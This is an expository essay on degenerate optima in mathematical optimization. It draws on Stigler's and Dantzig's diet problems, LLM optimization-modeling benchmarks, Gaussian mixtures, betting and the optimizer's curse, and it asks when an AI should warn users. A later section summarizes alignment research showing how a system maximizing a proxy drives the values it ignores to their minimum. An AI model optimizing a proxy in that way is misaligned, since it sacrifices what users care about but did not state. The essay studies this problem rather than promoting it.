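# When an AI should warn that the exact optimum of a stated objective is degenerate

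## Stated objectives, exact optima and the diet problem

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best option among many, where "best" means making a chosen number as large or as small as possible. Refineries use it to decide which crude oils to buy, and farms use it to mix chicken feed. For many such problems, software called a solver can find an answer that no other answer beats. Sometimes the person who asked for it rejects that answer because it sacrifices something they cared about but never wrote down. This is called a degenerate optimum. People have encountered degenerate optima for about as long as they have been able to solve optimization problems exactly, and the best-known early case concerns a man's diet.

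### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate of the least a man could spend on food in a year and still get adequate nutrition. He used retail prices for 77 foods from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and nine nutritional requirements from the National Research Council. Google's worked solution, *The Stigler Diet Problem*, lists the daily minimums as 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, 0.8 grams of calcium, 12 milligrams of iron, and set amounts of five vitamins.

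In the standard vocabulary, the diet problem's decision variables are the quantities the solver may choose, which are the amounts of each of the 77 foods. The objective function is the formula that scores a choice. It is the total cost, so lower is better. The constraints are the conditions every acceptable choice must meet. Each nutrient must reach its minimum, and no amount of food can be negative. The feasible set is all the shopping lists that satisfy the constraints, and the exact optimum is the feasible list with the best score.

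In symbols, let xᵢ be the dollars spent each day on food i, let aᵢⱼ be the amount of nutrient j that one dollar of food i buys, and let bⱼ be the daily minimum of nutrient j. The problem is then:

minimize x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₇

subject to a₁ⱼx₁ + a₂ⱼx₂ + … + a₇₇ⱼx₇₇ ≥ bⱼ for each nutrient j, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for each food i

This is a linear program, because the score and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. In *George Dantzig*, Lustig's interview for the professional society INFORMS, the mathematician who founded the subject in 1947 defined a linear program as a system of linear inequalities plus a linear form to optimize.

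*Optimized Diet*, a textbook section, gives a version of the diet problem small enough to check by hand. A restaurant must add 0.5 mg of vitamin A, 15 mg of vitamin C and 4 g of fiber to every dish. It can use carrots at €0.75 a kilo, white cabbage at €0.50, or pickled cucumbers from a forgotten stock in the cellar, which the accounts value at €0.15. The cheapest side dish that meets these requirements costs 7 cents and contains 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber. It is mostly cucumber because a gram of fiber costs 1.5 cents from cucumber and 2.5 cents from either of the other two. The textbook remarks that the dish probably wouldn't pass another inspection.

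Stigler had 77 foods to choose from and complained that there seemed to be no direct way to find the cheapest diet. He removed foods that some combination of other foods beat on every count, then experimented with the rest and arrived at a diet costing $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. In 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used Stigler's data to test the simplex method, Dantzig's new procedure for solving linear programs. The method starts at one corner of the feasible set and moves along the edges to better corners until it reaches the best one. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the true optimum of $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's figure.

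The optimal diet is grim. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists its foods as wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans. Stigler's own diet had evaporated milk instead of liver. A modern solver finds the optimum in milliseconds. In Google's solution, the diet costs $39.66 a year, of which $22.28 goes on beans. At 5.9 cents a pound, that buys a little over a pound of dried beans every day.

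Stigler wrote of his minimum-cost diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone," as quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist. Professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much, which he attributed to their allowance for taste, variety and the prestige of various foods. He also noted that a slightly bigger budget would buy much more variety. He deliberately left these considerations out because he wanted to find the cost of nutrition alone.

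So the bean diet was a good answer to Stigler's question, but it would be a terrible answer from a meal-planning app. The cases differ in how well the stated objective matches the intended objective. The stated objective is the quantity a user asks to maximize or minimize, together with the constraints they give. The intended objective is what the user wanted the stated objective to capture, including whatever they left unsaid. The two roughly coincided for Stigler, but they did not for Dantzig when he used the same mathematics to plan his own diet.

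### Dantzig's own diet

Dantzig had more reason than most to trust objective functions, because he introduced them to military planning. He told Lustig that during the Second World War, Air Force planners chose between possible plans by ground rules, and a big program had hundreds of them. A typical one was "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." In *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers, Reid and Dantzig, 1986), he recalls that his first model had no objective. He struggled for a while to add ground rules to it, then gave up and used a single objective function instead.

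Dantzig thought a leader who claimed to have considered all the alternatives was talking garbage, and he was surely right, since no general could compare millions of combinations. But under the old way of planning, the general looked at the plan and could object to it for reasons that appeared in nobody's rules, which an objective function couldn't do.

In 1952 Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation in California, where his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let the computer choose his meals, and told the story in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which Conversable Economist quotes at length. He put data for over 500 foods onto punch cards for RAND's IBM 701 and capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day. Cost no longer mattered to him. He wanted the program to maximize the feeling of being full, because he thought hunger was the trouble with diets. After much thought he decided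 to measure fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it, which seems sensible. His wife Anne agreed to cook whatever meals the program chose.

On the first evening he read her a menu over the phone that included 500 gallons of vinegar. She found the other items "a bit weird but conceivable".

Dantzig assumed there was a mistake and looked for it. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so the model counted every pound of vinegar as a pound of solid food. The 500 gallons also fit under the 1,500-calorie cap, so the data can't have listed vinegar at more than three calories a gallon. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

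The next day's menu again looked plausible, except that it included 200 bouillon cubes. This time he could not blame a bad entry. He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water, spat out the brine, and called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements had no upper limit on salt. The doctor said they didn't need one because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The experts had left out a real limit because every human reader would supply it. The salt limit was an omitted consideration, something the user cares about that appears in neither the objective function nor the constraints.

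Dantzig capped the bouillon cubes at three a day, which by his account is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming. The diet calculator that accompanies NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, an online introduction, still starts with a maximum of ten servings for every food, and the guide advises users to consider the output before following the diet.

On day three the menu included two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered a couple of cupfuls at most. As with the salt, the model had no limit on how much bran a person can eat, so Dantzig added one. The next menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. He found that the two foods were nutritionally similar. Because he had limited only bran, without stating what was wrong with the meal, the optimum moved to the nearest substitute.

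Anne then took over. She had been studying the menus and had found some good ideas in them. She put her husband on a diet she devised, and he lost 22 pounds.

The story may not have happened exactly as told. Dantzig gave Lustig a version with "a couple of gallons" of vinegar and a limit of two cubes. *Optimized Diet* has several liters of vinegar and says only that the story's truth is "not entirely out of the question." The quantities probably changed in the telling, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Anyone can reproduce it in a diet problem with three vegetables and a large supply of pickles.

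On all four days, the solver returned an optimal menu for the data on the cards. Checking the arithmetic would have found no errors. Checking the data would have helped only with the vinegar, and Dantzig found that bad entry because the menu was absurd. Each time, a person who had to cook or eat the food noticed the problem.

That kind of check can miss faults that only a nutritionist with a table of values would find. INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000) describes a re-run of Stigler's problem with 1998 prices and newer nutritional data. The optimum for a man aged 25 to 50 cost $1.78 a day and contained twelve foods, including oats, milk, peanut butter, bananas and cabbage. It covered all six official food groups, and apart from seven tablespoons of lard, nothing in it looked absurd. Yet the diet exceeded the upper limit for manganese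 and fell short on copper and polyunsaturated fat.

### When a language model sets up the problem

George Dantzig wrote the model, the IBM 701 solved it, and he and his wife Anne judged the result. The computer had no way to judge it, because the program represented vinegar only as a column of numbers, and changing the name would not have changed the solution.

A language model can take on nearly all of these jobs. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, gave models problems in ordinary language and had them work out the variables, objective and constraints, then write a program to solve them. In the simplest setup, the model got one attempt. In another, it could run its program, read the output or error message, and revise. A further setup also had the model keep a written formulation of the problem, which it could edit. The test covered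 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks and eleven open models, none larger than 27 billion parameters. The best combination of model and setup averaged about 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for the same model with a single attempt. These are small models, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what AI can do here.

Luo and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model submitted the optimal value of the objective, or correctly reported that the problem had no feasible solution or no finite optimum. The vinegar menu would get full marks, and a model would get no extra credit for pointing out the vinegar. Running the program doesn't necessarily help either. A wrong index can crash the code, which shows that something needs fixing, but 500 gallons of vinegar is a valid number and the code runs without error. The benchmark was built to measure whether models translate problems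 correctly, so this isn't a flaw in it, but a model can score highly without ever noticing that a solution is absurd.

A language model helping Dantzig, though, would have had the information it needed to notice the problem: his own words about losing weight and feeling full, the 500 gallons of vinegar in the output, and the background knowledge that vinegar is mostly water and that nobody drinks it by the gallon. It could have warned him before Anne started cooking.

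Stigler, on the other hand, already knew that beans are monotonous and wanted the minimum cost anyway, so repeated warnings would have been of little use to him. When should an AI warn a user that they might immediately reject the exact optimum of their clearly stated objective, instead of staying silent, quietly changing the problem or asking what they meant? And how can it recognize such cases well enough that its warnings are worth reading?

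## What makes an optimum degenerate

The vinegar menu and the $39.69 bean diet were both exact optima, but Dantzig rejected the first, while the second was a good answer to Stigler's question. A definition of "degenerate" has to separate the two cases. An exact optimum is degenerate when all of the following are true:

1. The solution satisfies every constraint the user gave, and no other such solution has a better score.
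2. The user would reject it once they saw and understood it.
3. Their reason would be something they already cared about when they made the request but did not state.

### What the conditions exclude

Suppose a school asks an AI for the cheapest schedule that puts exactly two teachers in each exam room, and the AI writes a model that allows at most two. The cheapest schedule then has no teachers at all. The school will reject it, but it isn't a degenerate optimum, because it breaks a rule the school stated. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this mistake as an example of the errors language models make when they turn a description into a mathematical model and code, and lists 83 types of them. For some of the language models it evaluated, up to 31.1% of the answers with the correct optimal value contained such an error. An AI that finds one should simply fix it, and needs to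 know nothing about the school beyond the original request to do so.

Rejection is also different from disappointment. A courier who asks for the shortest route through 40 addresses may hope to be home by four and learn that the best route takes until seven. That's bad news, but the courier wouldn't prefer any other route. Dantzig would have swapped the vinegar for a menu that scored much lower on his measure of fullness. One test for rejection is whether the user would trade the optimum for another feasible solution that scores no better. In symbols, if f is the stated score, higher is better, and x\* is the optimum, the user rejects x\* when they prefer some feasible y with f(y) ≤ f(x\*). The two scores can be equal because several solutions sometimes tie for best, and then the user can avoid the bad one without lowering the score.

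The requirement that the user already cared excludes later changes of mind. If someone books the cheapest Friday flight and their meeting then moves to Saturday, the ticket is useless, but the optimum wasn't degenerate. If the flight lands at 3 a.m. at an airport 60 miles from the city, the optimum probably was degenerate, because the traveler would have cared about the arrival time and airport when booking.

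Whether a user "already cared" about something depends on how they would have answered if asked before running the program, even if they had never thought about it. Dantzig had presumably never considered how much bran he could eat in a day, but he would surely have declined two pounds. This test doesn't draw a sharp line when people find out what they want by looking at the options. A couple might ask for the largest apartment they can afford, then see it and discover that they dislike high ceilings. If they couldn't have said so beforehand, it seems fairer to call that a change of mind, since no adviser could have learned it from them either.

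### The other meaning of "degenerate"

In linear programming, "degenerate" has an unrelated technical meaning. The simplex method describes each corner of the feasible set by a basis. If the problem has m equations, a basis is a choice of m variables to solve for, with the others set to zero. A corner is degenerate if one of the chosen variables also comes out as zero, which usually means that several bases describe the same corner. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) use the word this way in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, where they assume a nondegenerate problem so that each optimal corner has only one basis.

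A good plan can be degenerate in this sense. Say a baker can sell at most 10 loaves and 10 cakes a day, and the oven holds 20 items. The most profitable plan is to bake 10 of each. To turn the three limits into equations, the solver adds three variables: unmet demand for loaves, unmet demand for cakes, and empty oven space. All three are zero at the optimum, which leaves only the numbers of loaves and cakes nonzero, so any basis of three variables must include one that equals zero.

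*Fixing Improperly Working Models*, a textbook chapter by McCarl and Spreen (1997), warns that solvers can cycle endlessly at such corners, and reports that one printed "Sorry fellows we seem to be stuck." It recommends adding tiny, unequal numbers to the constraints, which gets the solver moving again but would not correct an absurd answer such as 500 gallons of vinegar.

### Infeasible, unbounded, ambiguous and harmful requests

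McCarl and Spreen sort bad outcomes into four cases: the solver fails, the problem is infeasible, the problem is unbounded, or the solver finds an "optimal" solution that is unacceptable. A problem is infeasible if no solution satisfies all the constraints, and unbounded if the score can improve without limit within them. Infeasible and unbounded problems have no exact optimum, so they can't have a degenerate one.

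Infeasible and unbounded problems are also much easier to notice. McCarl (1998), in *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, calls them the easy cases because the solver reports them, whereas spotting an unrealistic optimum always requires expectations about what the values should be. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a newer system in which a language model revises its optimization model whenever the solver reports an infeasible or unbounded problem, but a degenerate optimum does not trigger this revision.

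The same mistake can make a problem unbounded or give it a finite but degenerate optimum. FICO's solver manual page *Unboundedness* (2021) says that missing constraints or wrong signs are the typical cause of unbounded problems. McCarl makes a model of two farms unbounded by deleting the limit on rented land and entering a cattle price in cents instead of dollars. If he had kept the land limit, the wrong price would presumably have produced a finite plan with far too many cattle, and the solver would have reported success.

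An AI can understand a request exactly as written and still produce a degenerate optimum, which the user won't accept. This problem differs from ambiguity, where a request has more than one reading. For example, a user who asks for the fastest route to Portland may mean Oregon or Maine.

A harmful optimum isn't necessarily degenerate. Suppose a landlord asks which rent increases would bring in the most money, and the optimum drives out every elderly tenant. The plan is degenerate if the landlord would be appalled by it. If the landlord is fine with it, the plan is objectionable but not degenerate, and the question is whether the AI should help at all.

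### A score with no upper limit

One of the most common problems in statistics sits right on the border between unbounded and degenerate. A Gaussian mixture describes data as a blend of several bell curves, called components. A biologist who has measured 500 fish from two species might fit two components to the lengths and ask for the fit with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that gives the observed lengths the highest probability density. If the components have weights w₁ and w₂, means μ₁ and μ₂, and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the density at length x is:

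p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂)

Here N is the height of a bell curve at x. The likelihood is p(x) multiplied together over all 500 fish.

If the first component is centered on a single fish, the density at that fish grows without limit as σ₁ shrinks, because the height of a bell curve at its center is 1/(σ√(2π)). The second component still covers the other 499 fish, so their densities stay above some fixed positive number, and the product of all 500 densities goes to infinity. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) credits this result to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and Day in 1969. The fit is useless to the biologist because it uses one of its two curves for a single fish and puts both species under the other.

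The likelihood in this problem is unbounded, so strictly there is no best fit. If the biologist requires every standard deviation to be at least some small number s, the likelihood of n measurements can't exceed (1/(s√(2π)))ⁿ, and a best fit exists. This bound is the one-dimensional case of one that Mattei and Frellsen (2018) prove for a wider class of models in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*. If s is small enough, the best fit still has a spike on one fish, with σ₁ equal to s, and it meets all three conditions for a degenerate optimum.

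How narrow a spike must be to beat a proper two-component fit depends on the data. Making a spike on one fish ten times narrower multiplies the likelihood by only about ten. If two proper components give the lengths a likelihood 10³⁰ times higher than a single one does, the spike must be roughly 10³⁰ times narrower than an ordinary curve to have the higher likelihood. So when the species are easy to tell apart, almost any sensible lower limit on width solves the problem.

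Software may not report that the problem is unbounded, because programs fit mixtures in small steps and eventually stop, so they can return a finite score and a very narrow component. The *Gaussian mixture models* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, warns that the algorithm can reach infinite likelihood unless the user restrains the variances. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) counts how many components collapse into spikes in models that predict how long people watch something. In an existing model with three or six components, 5% to 10% collapsed. The paper's own model had no collapsed components at those sizes, but with twelve components nearly 48% collapsed, until the researchers added a penalty that kept the variances from vanishing.

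### Kinds of degenerate optimum

Some degenerate optima are trivial. If a delivery company asks for the plan that uses the least fuel but forgets to require that the parcels arrive, the optimum is to leave the vans parked. If Stigler's diet problem had no nutrient minimums, its optimum would be to eat nothing. In both cases, the objective minimizes the use of a resource, but no constraint requires the benefit that the resource was meant to provide. Carelessly worded mathematical statements can have similarly trivial answers. An AI can easily check for such optima by scoring the plan that does nothing.

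Other optima put everything into one option. A student with 20 hours to study for four exams wants the highest total mark and estimates a fixed gain per hour in each subject. The optimum is to spend all 20 hours on the subject with the highest gain. The student also wants to pass the other three exams, but maximizing the total mark doesn't require that.

Mistakes in the data produce another kind of degenerate optimum, as with Dantzig's vinegar and its water content of zero. In one of McCarl's farm examples, he removes the minimum for cattle sales and enters the corn yield on the second farm in pounds instead of bushels, so an acre yields 7,168 units instead of 128. The optimal plan is to give up cattle on that farm, rent 700 acres and plant 800 acres of corn, for a profit of almost $12.9 million. This counts as an omitted consideration because the farmer cared that the profit was real but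 had no reason to say so. If the farmer supplied the wrong yield, the plan is the true optimum of the stated problem, whereas an AI that mixed up the units solved the wrong problem. In both cases, correcting the number fixes the plan without changing the farmer's preferences.

Degenerate optima are hardest to spot when the harm is a side effect. A building manager might ask for the cheapest heating schedule that keeps the offices at 20°C during working hours. The optimum turns the heating off all weekend, and in January the pipes freeze. Every entry in the schedule looks ordinary, so noticing the problem requires thinking about how the schedule affects parts of the building that the objective leaves out.

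These kinds overlap. Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes were an extreme allocation, and their side effect was a dangerous amount of salt.

### The all-in bet

A bet with good odds is harder to judge than the cases so far, which are easy once someone points out the problem. Each round, a gambler stakes some of their money on a coin flip, with a 60% chance of winning the amount staked and a 40% chance of losing it. The user asks for the staking plan with the highest expected wealth after ten rounds.

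If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their money, each round multiplies their expected wealth by 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f. This is largest when f = 1, so the exact optimum is to stake everything every round, which multiplies expected wealth by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, over ten rounds. But a single loss wipes the gambler out, and the chance of winning all ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

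The usual alternative is the Kelly criterion, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. In this game that means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth after each round, 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The gambler should stake 20% of whatever they currently have. After ten rounds, the two plans compare as follows, with final wealth as a multiple of the starting amount:

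| | Stake everything | Stake 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 6.19 | 1.48 |
| Median wealth | 0 | 1.22 |
| Chance of finishing ahead | 0.6% | 63% |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0.11 |
| Best outcome | 1,024 | 6.19 |

Most people with savings would reject the all-in plan. They need the money for rent or retirement, and a 0.6% chance of being very rich doesn't make up for a 99.4% chance of having nothing. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested how people play the same game. They gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip at some point, but the other 43 never did, and the average bet was 15% of the player's money. They were betting money they had been given, so people betting their savings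 should be more careful still. However, the experiment capped winnings at $250, and players knew from the start that there was a maximum, which made very large bets less attractive.

But a user could sincerely want the all-in plan. Suppose a funder has 10,000 separate pots of $1,000, each used to play its own independent ten-round game. If the funder goes all-in with every pot, about 60 survive, each worth $1,024,000, for a total of around $62 million, give or take $8 million. Staking 20% each round would turn the same $10 million into about $15 million. The funder would be right to insist on the all-in plan and would find a warning about ruin largely irrelevant.

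This takes a lot of pots. With 100 pots, there is a 55% chance that none survives, and with 1,000 the chance is about 0.2%. The games must also be independent, because if all the pots depend on the same coin, the funder is in the saver's position. Outside wealth matters in a similar way. Haghani and Dewey point out that their players probably didn't regard $25 as all the money they had, and so should have been less risk averse.

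The word "expected" can be ambiguous. Statisticians use it for the average over all possible outcomes, but a user who writes "expected wealth" might mean the wealth they can reasonably expect to have, which under the all-in plan is zero. If so, the AI has optimized a quantity the user never had in mind.

The Kelly criterion, which recommends betting 20% here, assumes more tolerance for risk than most people have, as Haghani and Dewey note, so 20% isn't the correct answer for every user either. A gambler who follows it here ends up losing money 37% of the time. If an AI switched a nervous saver to the Kelly fraction without saying so, it would replace one objective the saver might reject with another.

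### Strange solutions that users want

In the mid-2000s, NASA needed small antennas for the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006) describes how a program designed one by searching through many bent-wire shapes. The antenna had an "unusual organic looking structure" that expert designers probably wouldn't have come up with. It met the mission's requirements, did without a circuit that a conventional design needed, and took about three person-months of work instead of five.

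The evolved antenna shows that a solution can look bizarre and still be exactly what the user wants. It wasn't strictly an exact optimum, because an evolutionary search doesn't prove that its result is the best possible. The engineers had listed what they needed from the antenna and, from past experience, had restricted the search to a single type of wire antenna. They then built the result and tested it. These steps probably covered nearly everything they cared about, since an antenna's appearance doesn't matter.

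NASA dropped the first evolved antenna designs because the mission's requirements changed while the antennas were going through flight testing, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The team adjusted the program and had new prototypes built and tested within a month, and one of the new designs flew in March 2006. The first antennas weren't degenerate, since the reason for dropping them arose only after they were designed.

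Sometimes a user wants an absurd optimum because it helps locate a mistake in the model. To find out why his farm model was unbounded, McCarl capped cattle and crop sales at a million units and solved it again. In the optimum, one farm fed a million cattle and rented about 900,000 acres. McCarl says the caps have to be large enough to produce unrealistic values, because the variables that take those values show him where the mistake is. An AI's warning that no farm can hold a million cattle would have been a false alarm, because he would have accepted that optimum. A farmer who asked for next year's plan and got the same output would need the warning.

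Nothing in the solution or the objective distinguishes McCarl from the farmer. Whether an optimum is degenerate depends on the user as well as the solution, so an AI can't tell from the numbers alone. Strangeness is still good evidence of degeneracy. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 requests have degenerate optima and 45 of those look strange, as do 95 of the 950 acceptable optima. A strange-looking optimum is then degenerate about a third of the time, compared with 5% for requests in general. That is a good reason to look more closely, but most strange-looking optima would still be acceptable, and five degenerate ones would look normal.

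## Why exact optima tend to be extreme

Dantzig's program gave him an absurd menu four days in a row, which suggests a systematic cause. People who write down an objective leave out some things they care about, and accepting less of them often improves the score. An exact optimizer makes every trade that improves the score, however small the gain and however large the sacrifice, so the omitted things tend to end up at very low levels.

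*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that nobody can list everything they care about for a machine, because there are too many such things and listing them takes too much thought and engineering. Most omissions are harmless, because an omitted concern matters only if some feasible solutions serve it better than others. Someone planning meals may also care about their sister's marriage and the next election, but no menu affects either.

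Giving up something the objective omits doesn't always improve the score. A courier who asks for the shortest route also saves fuel and wear on the van without having mentioned them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that stronger optimization of an imperfect measure doesn't always hurt, and that the effect depends on the measure, the options and the setting. It also warns against inferring too much from a correlation. Among ordinary dinners, dry weight is probably a decent guide to how full people feel, but the dinner with the greatest dry weight isn't an ordinary dinner, so it may not be the most filling.

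Constraints and weak search can also limit the damage. If a heating schedule has to keep a building above 5°C, the pipes won't freeze even if the solver minimizes fuel. A planner who compares six schedules by hand may never come across the terrible one. But constraints protect only what they cover, and linear programs the size of Stigler's have been solvable exactly since 1947, so weak search no longer offers much protection there.

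So exact optima tend to be extreme, but there are many exceptions. Several mechanisms can produce this tendency, and its strength depends on which one applies.

### Corners of the feasible set

In a linear program, some extremeness can be proved. If the variables can't be negative and the program has an optimum, then at least one optimum lies at a corner of the feasible set. A corner has no more nonzero variables than there are constraints, not counting the nonnegativity constraints. Stigler's problem has nine nutrient constraints, so some cheapest diet contains at most nine foods.

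The proof starts with an optimal diet of ten foods. A change in the ten amounts must satisfy nine equations to leave all nine nutrients unchanged. With ten unknowns, these equations have a solution in which some amounts change, so some swap among the foods preserves every nutrient. Neither this swap nor its reverse can lower the cost, because the diet is already optimal, so both must leave the cost unchanged. We can therefore continue the swap, in whichever direction uses up a food, until one of the ten runs out. The new diet costs the same and has at most nine foods.

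A nutrient that the diet supplies in excess doesn't restrict small swaps between foods, so the number of foods can't exceed the number of nutrients that are exactly at their minimum. The simplex method's answer to Stigler's problem has five foods, so it must supply at least five of the nine nutrients with no margin. If the flour contains slightly less of one of them than the table lists, the man gets too little of it.

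Even if the list had 7,700 foods instead of 77, some optimal diet would still contain at most nine. Capping each food changes this pattern only a little. At a corner, at most nine foods can have amounts strictly between zero and their caps, and every other food is either absent or at its cap.

The same theorem explains why the student spends all 20 hours on one exam, since the time budget is the only constraint. The all-in bet is similar, because expected wealth rises linearly with the stake. The Kelly criterion instead maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and an objective with diminishing returns like this can have a moderate optimum. But people often ask for the lowest cost, the shortest distance or the highest total, and these are often plain sums.

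A corner can still be a good solution, such as the baker's 10 loaves and 10 cakes. The theorem predicts answers with few ingredients and no slack, which is a problem only if the user wanted variety or a margin for error.

### What happens to the variables an objective ignores

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that a system that optimizes some aspects of a solution will often push the aspects it has no instructions about to extreme values, even when nothing in the problem is linear. This happens because the ignored variables use up something the score counts. For example, the building manager's offices go cold at weekends because warming them takes fuel.

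Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Because of a physical limit, lowering any attribute makes it possible to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximizes a proxy, a score that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could still improve the proxy, because lowering an ignored attribute slightly would make room to raise one that the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem, however, assumes that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Under that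 assumption, for any given level of well-being, optimization eventually leaves the person below it if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough.

Their example is a website that ranks posts. The designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the overall utility is the sum of the four. The physical limit is that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. To see the effect in numbers, suppose that every attribute has a minimum of zero and that the site starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being:

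| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest overall utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 99% of the best proxy score | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Exact optimum of the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first and then hurts. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy score eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being. If revenue is at a and diversity is at c, each small further gain in revenue reduces diversity by about a/c times as much. That ratio is 1 in the second row and 7 in the third, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero. An optimizer that stopped slightly short of the maximum would therefore do much less harm here, but this depends on the shape of the constraint. If the site had a fixed number of slots to divide among the four goals, the ratio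 would stay constant, and stopping at 99% would preserve very little diversity or well-being.

The model also assumes that the ignored attributes compete with the score, which the courier's example calls into question. It doesn't cover omitted goods that rise with the score. So the theorem is best read as showing what follows when the trade-offs exist, not how often they exist.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot holds every attribute the proxy omits at its current level, and the proxy values the remaining attributes the way the person does, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This requires the robot to know which attributes were omitted. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever they currently care about most, as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves only a short distance between updates. Dantzig updated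 his problem every day, but his solver jumped straight to the new optimum each time, so the second method's guarantee wouldn't have covered him.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through a useful intermediate state on its way to a goal worth M points. After reaching the goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state worth nothing. Under the true objective, the agent loses a point for each step it remains in the intermediate state. If the proxy objective mistakenly gives that state M/20 points, the policy with the best average score stays there forever and never reaches the goal. A job hunter could make the same mistake by asking for a plan that maximizes job offers, plus a small bonus for every application sent. The best-scoring plan might be to send applications all day and skip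 the interviews.

### Errors that look like opportunities

Even an objective that omits nothing can have a misleading optimum if the numbers in it are estimates. Suppose a caterer compares ten suppliers who would each cost $100 a week. The caterer's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of $10. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about $85 on average, so a caterer who picks that supplier will typically budget about $85 a week and pay $100.

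*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. When all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten (figures reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim, 2019). It reaches about two with thirty options.

The proof takes two lines. Let Vᵢ be the estimated value of option i and μᵢ its true value, with higher being better. Let p be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then Vₚ ≥ V_b and μₚ ≤ μ_b, so:

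Vₚ − μₚ ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand side is the disappointment, and the right-hand side is the error in the estimate for one fixed option. That error averages zero, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler report that with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. Their original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. Errors that push all the estimates the same way also weaken the effect, because they don't change the ranking.

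The caterer's disappointment is mild, since no other supplier would have been cheaper. The curse does more harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Ten boxes of gold coins have labels estimating their contents. One label is reliable and reads 50. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels have random errors of up to about 20 coins, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

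An optimizer choosing among hundreds of foods is in the same position, but with many more labels to choose from. If the table had listed vinegar as less filling than it is, Dantzig would never have found out, because the program would have left vinegar off the menu. Only errors that make a food look better can put it on the menu. Suppose 1% of his 500 or so foods had a serious error. Five foods drawn at random would include a faulty entry about 5% of the time, but the five with the best scores would include one far more often, because a large enough error in a food's favor puts it at the top of the list.

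Finance researchers have argued about this since the 1980s. In Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio, the investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, and an optimizer finds the mix with the best balance of return and risk. Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem was "its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". An asset whose return the investor has overestimated looks better than it is, so the optimizer gives it a large share of the portfolio. Without constraints, the resulting portfolio can be worse than one with the same amount in every asset.

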